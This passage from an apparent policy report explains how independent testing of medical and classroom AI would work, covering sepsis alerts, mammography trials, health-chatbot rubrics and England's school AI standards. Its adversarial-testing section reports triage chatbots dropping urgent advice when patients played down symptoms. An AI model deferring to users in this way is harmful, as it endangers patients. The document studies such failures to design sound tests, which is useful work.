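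The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)), but its firm commitments are narrower. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to their devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and in which class, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The government will only "explore" staged authorisation, and a timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027. The Airlock's third phase, which also opened for applications on 6 October, will test ways of monitoring devices in use (Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026)).

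Nothing comparable is under way for schools. England has published safety standards for AI products in education, but suppliers don't need outside approval before schools use their AI tutors.

| Product | Who must check it before use | Evidence required | In-house and non-profit builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, medical | Notified body from class IIa; the maker alone in class I | Quality system, technical file and clinical evaluation | Hospitals need no notified body for their own tools, on conditions; other non-profits follow the same rules as companies |
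| EU, classroom | The provider itself, for listed uses, from 2 December 2027 | The provider's own documents | Same duties; each state decides whether to fine public authorities |
| US, medical | The FDA; nobody for exempt decision support | Usually similarity to an existing device and a test of accuracy | No clear exemption, but little enforcement against hospitals |
| US, classroom | Nobody at federal level | None at federal level | No difference |
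| Great Britain, medical | The maker alone for most software; an Approved Body for higher classes | Technical file, or a CE mark | Device rules mostly don't cover a hospital's own tools; NHS safety standards do in England |
| Great Britain, classroom | Nobody | None by law | No difference |

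## How would independent testing of a medical AI work?

A notified body or the FDA mostly reads what the maker has written about its product. An independent test runs the product on patients the maker has never seen. Researchers have tried every stage of such a test on real products, though seldom all of them on the same product. The example used here to explain the stages is an imaginary sepsis alert that a company wants to sell to hospitals. Chatbots need some extra stages because their advice depends on what people type.

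### Deciding what to test

The checker first defines the software's intended use precisely enough to test. "Detects sepsis" is too vague. A better definition would be that the software monitors adults in the emergency department and on the wards, and alerts a nurse when a patient is likely to develop sepsis within 12 hours. This excludes children, specifies who acts on an alert, and makes an alert wrong if the patient doesn't develop sepsis in that time.

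Next, the checker meets with nurses, doctors and the maker's engineers to list the ways the product could hurt someone, and assigns a test to each.

| Hazard | Test |
|---|---|
| The software can't score a patient because a blood result hasn't arrived | Count the sepsis patients who had no score before they became ill |
| Nurses get so many false alarms that they stop responding | Count the alerts per real case, at the setting the ward will use |
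| The alert repeats what doctors already suspect | Ignore alerts that come after the first order for antibiotics |
| Records arrive late, incomplete or in a new format | Feed the software damaged records and see whether it stops or guesses |
| The software works worse for some patients | Break the results down by age, sex, ethnic group and ward |

Epic, the medical records company, advises hospitals to disregard its newer sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this left 30% of sepsis patients at the University of Michigan without a usable score before they met the criteria for sepsis. For image-reading software, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests on difficult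 inputs, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants, before the software influences anyone's care.

### Three measures of accuracy

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, which is the measure a nurse notices.

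Makers tend to advertise the first two, but the third also depends on *prevalence*, which is how common the condition is among the patients. For example, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 10,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A, 5% have sepsis | Hospital B, 1% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 400 | 80 |
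| Patients without sepsis | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 950 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 400 of 1,350, or 30% | 80 of 1,070, or 7% |

As a formula, with *p* for prevalence, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals. In Hospital A, a nurse who answers ten alerts finds three patients with sepsis. In Hospital B, a nurse has to answer about 13 alerts to find one, and may well stop answering them. A certificate that gave only these two figures would be correct for both hospitals, but Hospital B would not learn from it how many false alerts to expect.

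Hospital B could set the software to alert only at higher scores, which would remove many false alarms but miss more cases of sepsis. Because every threshold trades one error for the other, researchers often summarise a model by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many alerts a ward should expect.

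### Hidden data, and the history of Epic's alert

The checker then collects records from hospitals that played no part in development, and hides the records and diagnoses from the maker. A maker that has seen the cases can adjust its software until it gets them right, and the test results are then a poor guide to how the software will perform at other hospitals. The records can stay at the hospitals. Wong and colleagues had each site run the same analysis on its own patients, then pooled only the results.

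External validation found that Epic's first sepsis model performed worse than the company had reported. By 2021 the model was running in hundreds of American hospitals, and Epic's own documents put its AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and got 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It raised alerts on 18% of all patients, and 12% of those alerts were right. Calculating from the model's sensitivity and specificity gives the same 12% for a hospital where about 7% of patients have sepsis.

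The gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes the study's senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, as saying that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and excluded any score that came after a clinician had acted.

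Epic replied that the hospital's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to catch more cases and will accept more false alarms, and that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do first. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about definitions. This is why an independent checker is valuable, since somebody without a stake in the result has to choose the definition before anyone sees the scores. Other outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

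Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. It outperformed the old model in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. They then calculated the score threshold each system would need to catch 60% of the sepsis patients who had a usable score.

| Health system | Sepsis patients with no usable score | Visits with sepsis, among the rest | Alert threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
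|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 30% | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15% | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 10% | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 20% | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these patients. If Emory had used Michigan's 14, its nurses would have had many more false alarms. These differences remained even though each hospital had already tuned the model to its own patients. Prevalence doesn't explain the whole pattern either, since MetroHealth had the least sepsis but a higher share of correct alerts than Michigan. The software was better at distinguishing sick patients from well ones there, probably because more of MetroHealth's patients arrived already infected, and sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict. Specificity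 therefore also varies between hospitals. A certificate can establish that a product is well made and has worked somewhere, but each hospital still has to measure how it performs on its own patients and choose its own threshold.

The first column affects how to interpret the 60%. If patients with no usable score count as misses, the alert at Michigan caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Whether to count them as misses depends on the alert's intended use, since a patient who already has sepsis on arrival may not need software to detect it.

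How the checker counts alerts matters even more. The last column counts each visit once, by its first alert. The software rescored patients every 15 minutes, so Wong and colleagues also counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that count, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. A maker could truthfully quote either this figure or the one in the last column. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

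Outside testing did not end the use of the weaker model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, compared with 95 on the new one. The editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to test such models locally, just as they already pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. Large university hospitals can do that, but a small hospital would need a regional checker or a shared service.

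### Breaking the results down by patient group

An average can hide a group of patients for whom the software fails, so the checker repeats the analysis by age, sex, ethnic group and any other feature on the hazard list. Wong and colleagues did this and found that the software performed about as well in each group as the group's rate of sepsis would predict.

The size of the smallest group limits how reliable such a finding is. MetroHealth's data covered more than 100,000 visits but only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If the software caught 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. A checker can pool data from several hospitals or collect more records from small groups, and should publish the margin of error with the result. Lunde reviewed the evidence on devices with FDA clearance and found that studies often left out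 vulnerable patients and did little analysis of subgroups.

### How many clean cases show that a failure is rare?

Some failures, such as triage software sending a stroke patient back to bed, are so serious that they have to be very rare. A test that finds no such failures does not prove that none will happen.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is called the upper 95% bound. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 cases with no failures, the rate could still be 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the checker needs about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one failure.

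Among the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week, a rate of 1 in 10,000 comes to 30,000 people.

The cases also have to be independent. Ramaswamy and colleagues got 960 answers from ChatGPT Health, but from only 60 cases. If every answer had been right, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 0.3% for 960 separate cases and 5% for 60. The true bound would lie somewhere between the two, because 16 versions of one asthma attack give the checker much less information than 16 different patients. The same rule limits what the Kenyan trial of AI Consult could detect. Even if all 9,691 patients had seen a clinician with the tool, and none had come to harm from it, the trial could only have ruled out a harm rate above about 1 in 3,200.

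The checker can write many artificial cases for the hazards it already knows about, and leave the rest to supervised use under staged authorisation.

### Running silently beside normal care

Stored records are tidier than the data a working hospital produces, so testers can also run a *silent trial*, or shadow mode. The software scores real patients as they arrive, but no clinician sees the scores, so a mistake can't affect treatment.

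*The silent trial* describes a model that failed at this stage. The team had trained it to predict from images which infants had an obstructed kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. The team found that the new patients' ages were different, the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in another format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. No one was harmed, and the hidden-data stage might have missed the problem if the stored images had all been in the old format.

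British hospitals also use this method. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team hid the software's output from radiologists and compared it with their findings afterwards. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare the hazard record that English safety standards require. The hospital's own staff ran the test, which is usually necessary because only they have the live data. An outside checker could still set the pass mark in advance and recalculate the result.

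Silent trials can't show whether nurses would act on the alerts, or whether acting would help. They are also hard to run once a hospital depends on an earlier version of the model. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both Epic models silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed a working alert, so staff got the new model's alerts while the old model ran in the background.

### Testing the effect on patients

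*AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals use AI to improve patients' outcomes, and that researchers should judge it by those outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. The CONCERN trial tested a tool built by non-profit institutions this way, and university researchers in Sweden did the same for a commercial tool.

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer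 screening*, radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI support, and they found 29% more cancers. The university lists cancer charities and research bodies as funders, and no AI company.

Finding more cancers isn't enough to prove that screening improved, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose *interval cancers* as their main measure. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be aggressive.

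The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026:

| Measure | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a *non-inferiority* design, meaning the researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse. They decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The abstract of *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* reports a rate 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just inside the 20% margin, so the software passed. Lund University's headline was about fewer missed cancers, but the difference was 82 against 93, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. The gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive kind,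 which makes it less likely that the software was mostly finding harmless tumours.

The trial also shows the effect of prevalence. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which about 22 in every 1,000 women screened with AI support were called back for further tests and 6.1 in every 1,000 had cancer. Although specificity was above 98%, only about three in ten of the women called back had cancer.

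The MASAI trial tested a company's software, Transpara, in combination with a particular scoring rule and Swedish radiologists. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to save, so it would need its own trial. Public and charitable money paid for MASAI, and every other buyer of Transpara can now use the results for free. That may be the strongest practical argument for public checking of private software.

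### Updates, drift and a rule for switching it off

The Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the software, which had been updated by the time the results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers, the two versions gave the top score to nearly the same share, 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looks like an improvement, or at least no worse. A checker who kept a hidden set of mammograms could reach that conclusion in days, but the hidden test can't show how radiologists would work with the new scores. A sensible rule would be to rerun the hidden test for every update, repeat the silent trial for large updates, and run a new randomised trial only when the way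 staff use the product changes.

A model's performance can also drift while its software stays the same. In Healthcare Today's *Monitoring the risks of AI embedded in healthcare* (2026), Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, cites an FDA warning that changes in equipment, data collection procedures and patients can make a model perform differently in use than it did in development.

Measuring drift in an alert is hard because a working alert changes the records used to judge it. If a nurse responds early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. If the alert makes doctors order more blood cultures and antibiotics, more patients will meet a definition of sepsis based on those orders, and the alert will look better than it is. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. They compared the overall rate of sepsis before and after the new model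 arrived and found no significant change, which is somewhat reassuring.

The checker and the hospital should write the rule for withdrawing the alert before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the product. Suppose a quarter of alerts were right in the silent trial. Each month, clinicians review 200 alerts picked at random and expect about 50 to be right. If accuracy hasn't changed, fewer than 38 will be right in only about one month in 50. If the true share of correct alerts fell to 15%, fewer than 38 would be right in more than nine months out of ten. The hospital could investigate after one month below 38 and switch the alert off after two in a row. Clinicians would also have to look at patients who developed sepsis without any alert, since reviewing alerts doesn't reveal missed cases.

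A hospital can follow such a rule only if it can manage without the software. Staff need to keep up the older screening method, or switching the software off will look more dangerous than continuing to use it.

### Chatbots and who writes the marking scheme

A sepsis alert can be marked right or wrong, but a chatbot writes several paragraphs, and a checker has to decide whether they are good advice. Checkers usually use a *rubric*, a list of things for which a reply earns or loses points. For someone with severe asthma, a rubric might give ten points for telling the person to go to hospital now and five for asking whether the inhaler has helped, and subtract eight for suggesting they wait until tomorrow. A reply that asked about the inhaler but advised waiting would score −3 out of a possible 15.

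The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). The 262 physicians came from 60 countries. Shah, a researcher on the rival MedHELM tests, called grading against physicians' criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

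Physicians don't always agree when grading a chatbot's replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those about referring people to emergency care. Differences in how strictly individual physicians graded explained very little of the disagreement. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. Better-written cases would therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case, so a checker should use several physicians per case and treat a gap of a few points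 between two chatbots as a tie.

The choice of marker also matters, because scores from different markers can't be compared. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues regraded one of OpenAI's models using a Google model as the marker instead of GPT-4.1. The OpenAI model's score rose by 6.9 points on the full test and by 11.6 on the hardest questions, but fell by 6.4 on a part that covers only criteria physicians had agreed on. The Google model's grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched each other, so neither marker is obviously wrong.

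A model can score well on average and still handle emergencies badly. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they were still unreliable in emergencies. Models have improved since then, but a checker would still want a separate pass mark for each serious hazard, so that good advice on sleep couldn't make up for bad advice on asthma.

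OpenAI has also built a harder version, HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on it, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and GPT-5.4 without the clinical set-up scored 48.1. The higher score may reflect better answers, but the doctors' marking scheme may also reward thoroughness, which is easy for a model and time-consuming for a busy doctor. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises the question of how much of the 11-point gain over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical set-up rather than the design of the test.

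Doctors wrote the criteria for both tests, but OpenAI commissioned them, chose the questions, supplied the marker for HealthBench and then tested its own models on them. Publishing HealthBench let outsiders such as Borgohain and Mariathas find its weaknesses, but it also lets any developer train on the questions. An independent checker needs questions that no developer has seen. *EvidenceAgentBench* gets them by drawing its answers from medical reviews published since July 2026, after the major commercial models had finished training.

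The test used to check a medical AI also needs checking. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an AI model rewrite Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 cases in patients' words, and a physician who reviewed the rewrites found that eight had changed the urgency or the content. Two AI markers disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers. A physician then reviewed 15 of the most disputed answers, and the official answer key accepted his choice of the right level of care for only six.

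### Trying to break it

Ordinary questions seldom expose the worst behaviour, so checkers also do *adversarial testing*, in which they deliberately push the system towards a mistake. Security firms separately test whether an attacker can break into it. For health advice, the most useful pressure may come from an ordinary patient who doesn't want to go to hospital.

*SIM-UT* (2026) tested working triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma, using software to play patients in more than 5,000 turns of conversation in several languages. When the simulated patient played down a symptom without giving any new information, the chatbots tended to withdraw their urgent advice and end the conversation. In the Kenyan version, the chatbot at first kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After its makers revised it, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma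 kept to their advice in all nine.

The result shows how quickly a maker can repair a fault once someone finds it. But nine scenarios without a failure are still very few, and by the exact version of the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 28%. The makers may also have tuned the chatbot to those scenarios, so a checker would write new ones for the second round.

Complaints would not have revealed this fault, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A patient who says their chest pain is probably nothing will be pleased when the chatbot agrees, so satisfaction scores can rise as a chatbot becomes more dangerous.

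### Testing with real people

A medical AI can also be tested with real people instead of simulated patients. The University of Oxford led a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. One group used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3), and the other used whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine. Each person had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it.

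When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. People who used the same chatbots identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. The group without chatbots identified the condition more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Much of the chatbots' accuracy was lost in their conversations with users.

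Both the users and the chatbots contributed to the loss. Users didn't know which details mattered, gave them bit by bit, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. GPT-4o gave different advice to two volunteers who described the same bleed around the brain, with headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the one who described having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to seek help immediately. When the other described a "terrible headache", it suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

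University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) concludes that such systems need testing with diverse, real users before release. The case for this is strong, though the trial has weaknesses. The volunteers followed a script, and someone in real pain may describe it differently. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones are better at asking for missing details. Adam Mahdi, who ran the research, points out that the models' medical knowledge was already hard to improve, so a model that knows more won't necessarily help. Single-message tests also miss how well chatbots ask patients for more information. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 60% of the free-text answers to the emergency cases made the advice depend on something the patient was to check or report, but no one was there to reply.

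A larger study in October 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, offered 5,960 American adults with their own health concerns a chatbot on the Google Health App to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one of two more structured versions. Clinicians judged all three similarly safe, and people who used the structured versions felt better prepared. But every group had a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether preparing with one is better than preparing alone. Participants also gave their opinions right after the conversation, before they had seen the doctor.

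A trial with people takes months, and chatbots change faster than that. OpenAI gave its free users a new default model in March 2026 and another in May. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that Ramaswamy and colleagues assessed ChatGPT Health at a single point in time and that updates may change the results. A checker could run hidden rubrics and simulated patients on each new version, and repeat the trial with real people perhaps once a year to check whether the automatic tests still predict how people fare.

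The developer is by far the best placed to monitor a medical AI day to day. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that automatic monitors check live conversations, and that the share of health answers with at least one suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't say what the share was. An independent checker would need that number, as well as access to a random sample of the conversations, with names removed, to see what the monitors had missed.

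## How would independent testing of classroom AI work?

Someone testing a sepsis alert can look up which patients developed sepsis. Schools keep no such record of the pupils whom a chatbot misled or discouraged from thinking for themselves, so a tester of classroom AI must first decide what the product should do. The British government has set this out in some detail for England, but it doesn't yet check whether suppliers comply.

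### England's thirteen standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) is guidance on what AI products should do to be safe in schools and colleges. The department updated it on 19 January 2026, adding the last four of its thirteen headings: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. An outsider could test a product against some of the headings by using it, but would need the supplier's help with others.

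| Headings | Example of what DfE expects | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering; security | Blocks harmful content, even when the pupil misspells words or writes in another language | Try to get round the blocks |
| Monitoring and reporting; mental health | Alerts the school when a pupil seems to be at risk | Set up a pretend school and wait for the alert |
| Cognitive development; emotional and social development; manipulation | Gives hints before answers, sets time limits, avoids flattery | Hold long scripted conversations |
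| Privacy and data protection; intellectual property | Doesn't train models on pupils' work without permission | Inspect the supplier's systems |
| Stated purpose; educational use cases; design and testing; governance | Publishes its intended use, assesses risks, handles complaints | Read the documents |

The standards are non-statutory, according to Chantler-Hicks in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*. A supplier that ignores them breaks no law, except where they restate laws that bind it, such as the rules on children's data. Buyers give the standards force, since a school can refuse a product that falls short, and the companies designing England's AI tutors have to meet them.

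Suppliers assess their own products. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), whose planning tools 2,300 schools use, published a table explaining how it met every standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped DfE develop the standards. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* lists 13 questions schools can use to check any AI tool, and marks the company's own AI tutor against them. Both companies may be right, but a school can't tell from such a table. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new sections.

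The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that existing approaches rely on documents and don't test whether a product works safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how systems behave. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the Department for Education began consulting in November 2026 on a certification scheme that it would run itself, and that joining may become a legal requirement if few suppliers volunteer. Ministers had earlier promised only to "consider consulting" on one, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

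Any certifier would first have to decide what the standards mean in practice, and that work has barely begun. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited the public to send in pictures of imaginary products that meet the standards, fail them or are borderline, for a guide the university is preparing with the DfE.

### Does help come in steps?

Under the cognitive development heading, a tutor should by default start with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try something, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, summed this up as "encourage, not spoon feed".

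A tester can turn this into a scale. Suppose the pupil has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20.

| Level of help | What the tutor writes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Asks what the pupil has tried |
| 1 | Asks what would leave 3*x* on its own |
| 2 | Subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3*x* = 15 |
| 3 | Gives the answer, *x* = 5 |

The tester then writes a few hundred problems the supplier has never seen, and has a program play two kinds of pupil. The first never tries. It asks for the answer, types "idk", claims the teacher allowed it, and asks again. The tutor fails if it ever reaches level 3. The second pupil makes honest mistakes, such as adding 5 and getting 3*x* = 25, and stays stuck. The tutor fails if it keeps repeating the same hint. Without the second pupil, a tutor that refused all help would get a perfect score.

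The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a genuine attempt. A pupil who types "is it 7?" may have worked something out or may be guessing until the tutor gives the answer. The tester has to publish a rule before the test, just as someone had to define sepsis before anyone could score Epic's alert. The tester should use real pupils' messages, such as those from the Khanmigo trial, to guide the test scripts.

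Testers should ask an AI tutor for the answer more than once per problem. If the tutor gives in to 5% of requests, a test that asks once will find a 5% failure rate. A pupil who asks six times would get the answer in about 26% of conversations (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26), and more often if repeated requests make the tutor more likely to give in. Testers should report the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the answer and how many requests it took.

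Developers already measure something close to this. *EduGuard* (2026), which presents a tutor for programming students, reports "leakage" rates for rival designs. A tutor built on GPT-4o-mini leaked answers 22.7% of the time, and one built on Meta's Llama to teach by questioning did so 25.4% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. A supplier's description of its tutor as Socratic is therefore weak evidence that it withholds answers. Much less is known about long conversations. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports no known earlier study of whether a guarded tutor changes its help as a pupil stays stuck.

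### Missed distress and false alarms

DfE also expects products for pupils to detect signs of distress, including mentions of suicide or self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", a sudden rise in requests for help, heavy use at night, and repeated refusal to end a session. The product should then point the pupil to support and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

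Child mental health clinicians would write the test conversations and agree on the right response to each before testing begins. Some would contain a clear statement of suicidal thoughts in the middle of a fractions exercise. Others would contain only hints, or the slang and misspellings that teenagers use. In a third set, the pupil would only seem to be at risk, for example because she complains that homework is killing her or is writing an essay on the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*. The arrest of a Fairview Middle School girl over a joke shows how a false alarm can harm a pupil.

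The tester can register a fictional school and name itself as the safeguarding lead. This checks whether the product recognises distress and whether its alert reaches the right person. A product can do the first and still alert someone who left the school last year. Some test conversations should take place outside school hours, for example at 11 p.m.

Each product then gets two error rates, and the balance between them depends on how rare distress is. Suppose pupils at a school have 5,000 conversations a week with an AI tutor, and ten show real distress.

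| Setting | Distress caught | Distress missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% of the rest | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |

A safeguarding lead who gets 109 alerts a week may start skimming them, while one who gets 16 can read them all but will never hear about four children. DfE's tiered responses make this trade-off a little easier. The tutor can show a helpline to anyone who might be distressed, which does almost no harm if it is wrong, and alert the safeguarding lead only when the signs are stronger. The tester should score these two actions separately.

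The tester can't use the scripts' false alarm rate in that table, because the clinicians made the look-alikes deliberately difficult. For a realistic rate, the tester needs thousands of ordinary school conversations with names removed. By the rule of three, it also needs hundreds of scripts with real distress before it can call misses rare.

Assessors will disagree more about marking the replies than about counting the alerts. Under the Department for Education's guidance, replies should use language that is "non-validating and non-pathologising" and always direct the pupil to human help. Assessors can easily check whether a reply directs the pupil to help, but clinicians could reasonably differ over whether "that sounds really hard" validates a child's despair or only acknowledges it. Several clinicians should therefore mark each reply, as several physicians should for health chatbots.

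### Harms that build up over weeks

Some of the signs DfE lists appear only across several messages. For example, a child who refuses to end a session every evening for a month may have come to depend on the software, while a single refusal means little. DfE also expects products to avoid cultivating personal relationships, enforce time limits that pupils can't bypass, and report prolonged use to teachers.

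To test for problems that build up over many sessions, a simulated pupil could hold 30 sessions with the tutor over six weeks. At first it asks only about maths. Later it greets the tutor like a friend, mentions eating lunch alone, and logs on after midnight, but no single message would trigger an alert. The tester checks whether the school gets a warning about the pattern. The simulated pupil also asks the same maths question in the first and last sessions, so the tester can see whether the tutor has started giving answers sooner or flattering the pupil more. The supplier would have to provide a way to move the product's clock forward, or each test would take six weeks.

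Simulated pupils can show how a product behaves, but records of real students can reveal whether they become dependent on it or lose a skill. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study in which the time students spent on word problems began to fall in early 2023, while time on graphing problems barely changed. The gap widened every quarter. By the end of 2025, high school students were spending 31% less time on each word problem and college students 27% less, while fifth graders' times had hardly changed. The researchers think some students were getting AI to answer in seconds. A general loss of effort is a less likely explanation because time on graphing problems held steady, though time spent is only a rough guide to learning.

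No test of a tutor's replies would have found this, because each answer that a student pasted in may have been excellent.

### Learning, measured without the tool

A pupil with a chatbot can hand in better work while learning less, so pupils have to take tests of learning without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) showed how much the quality of pupils' work can differ from what they learn. Their experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

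In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without help. During practice, one group of classes had only their books and notes, another had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and the third had a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
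|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with teachers' hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports exam effects of −0.19 and −0.01 standard deviations.

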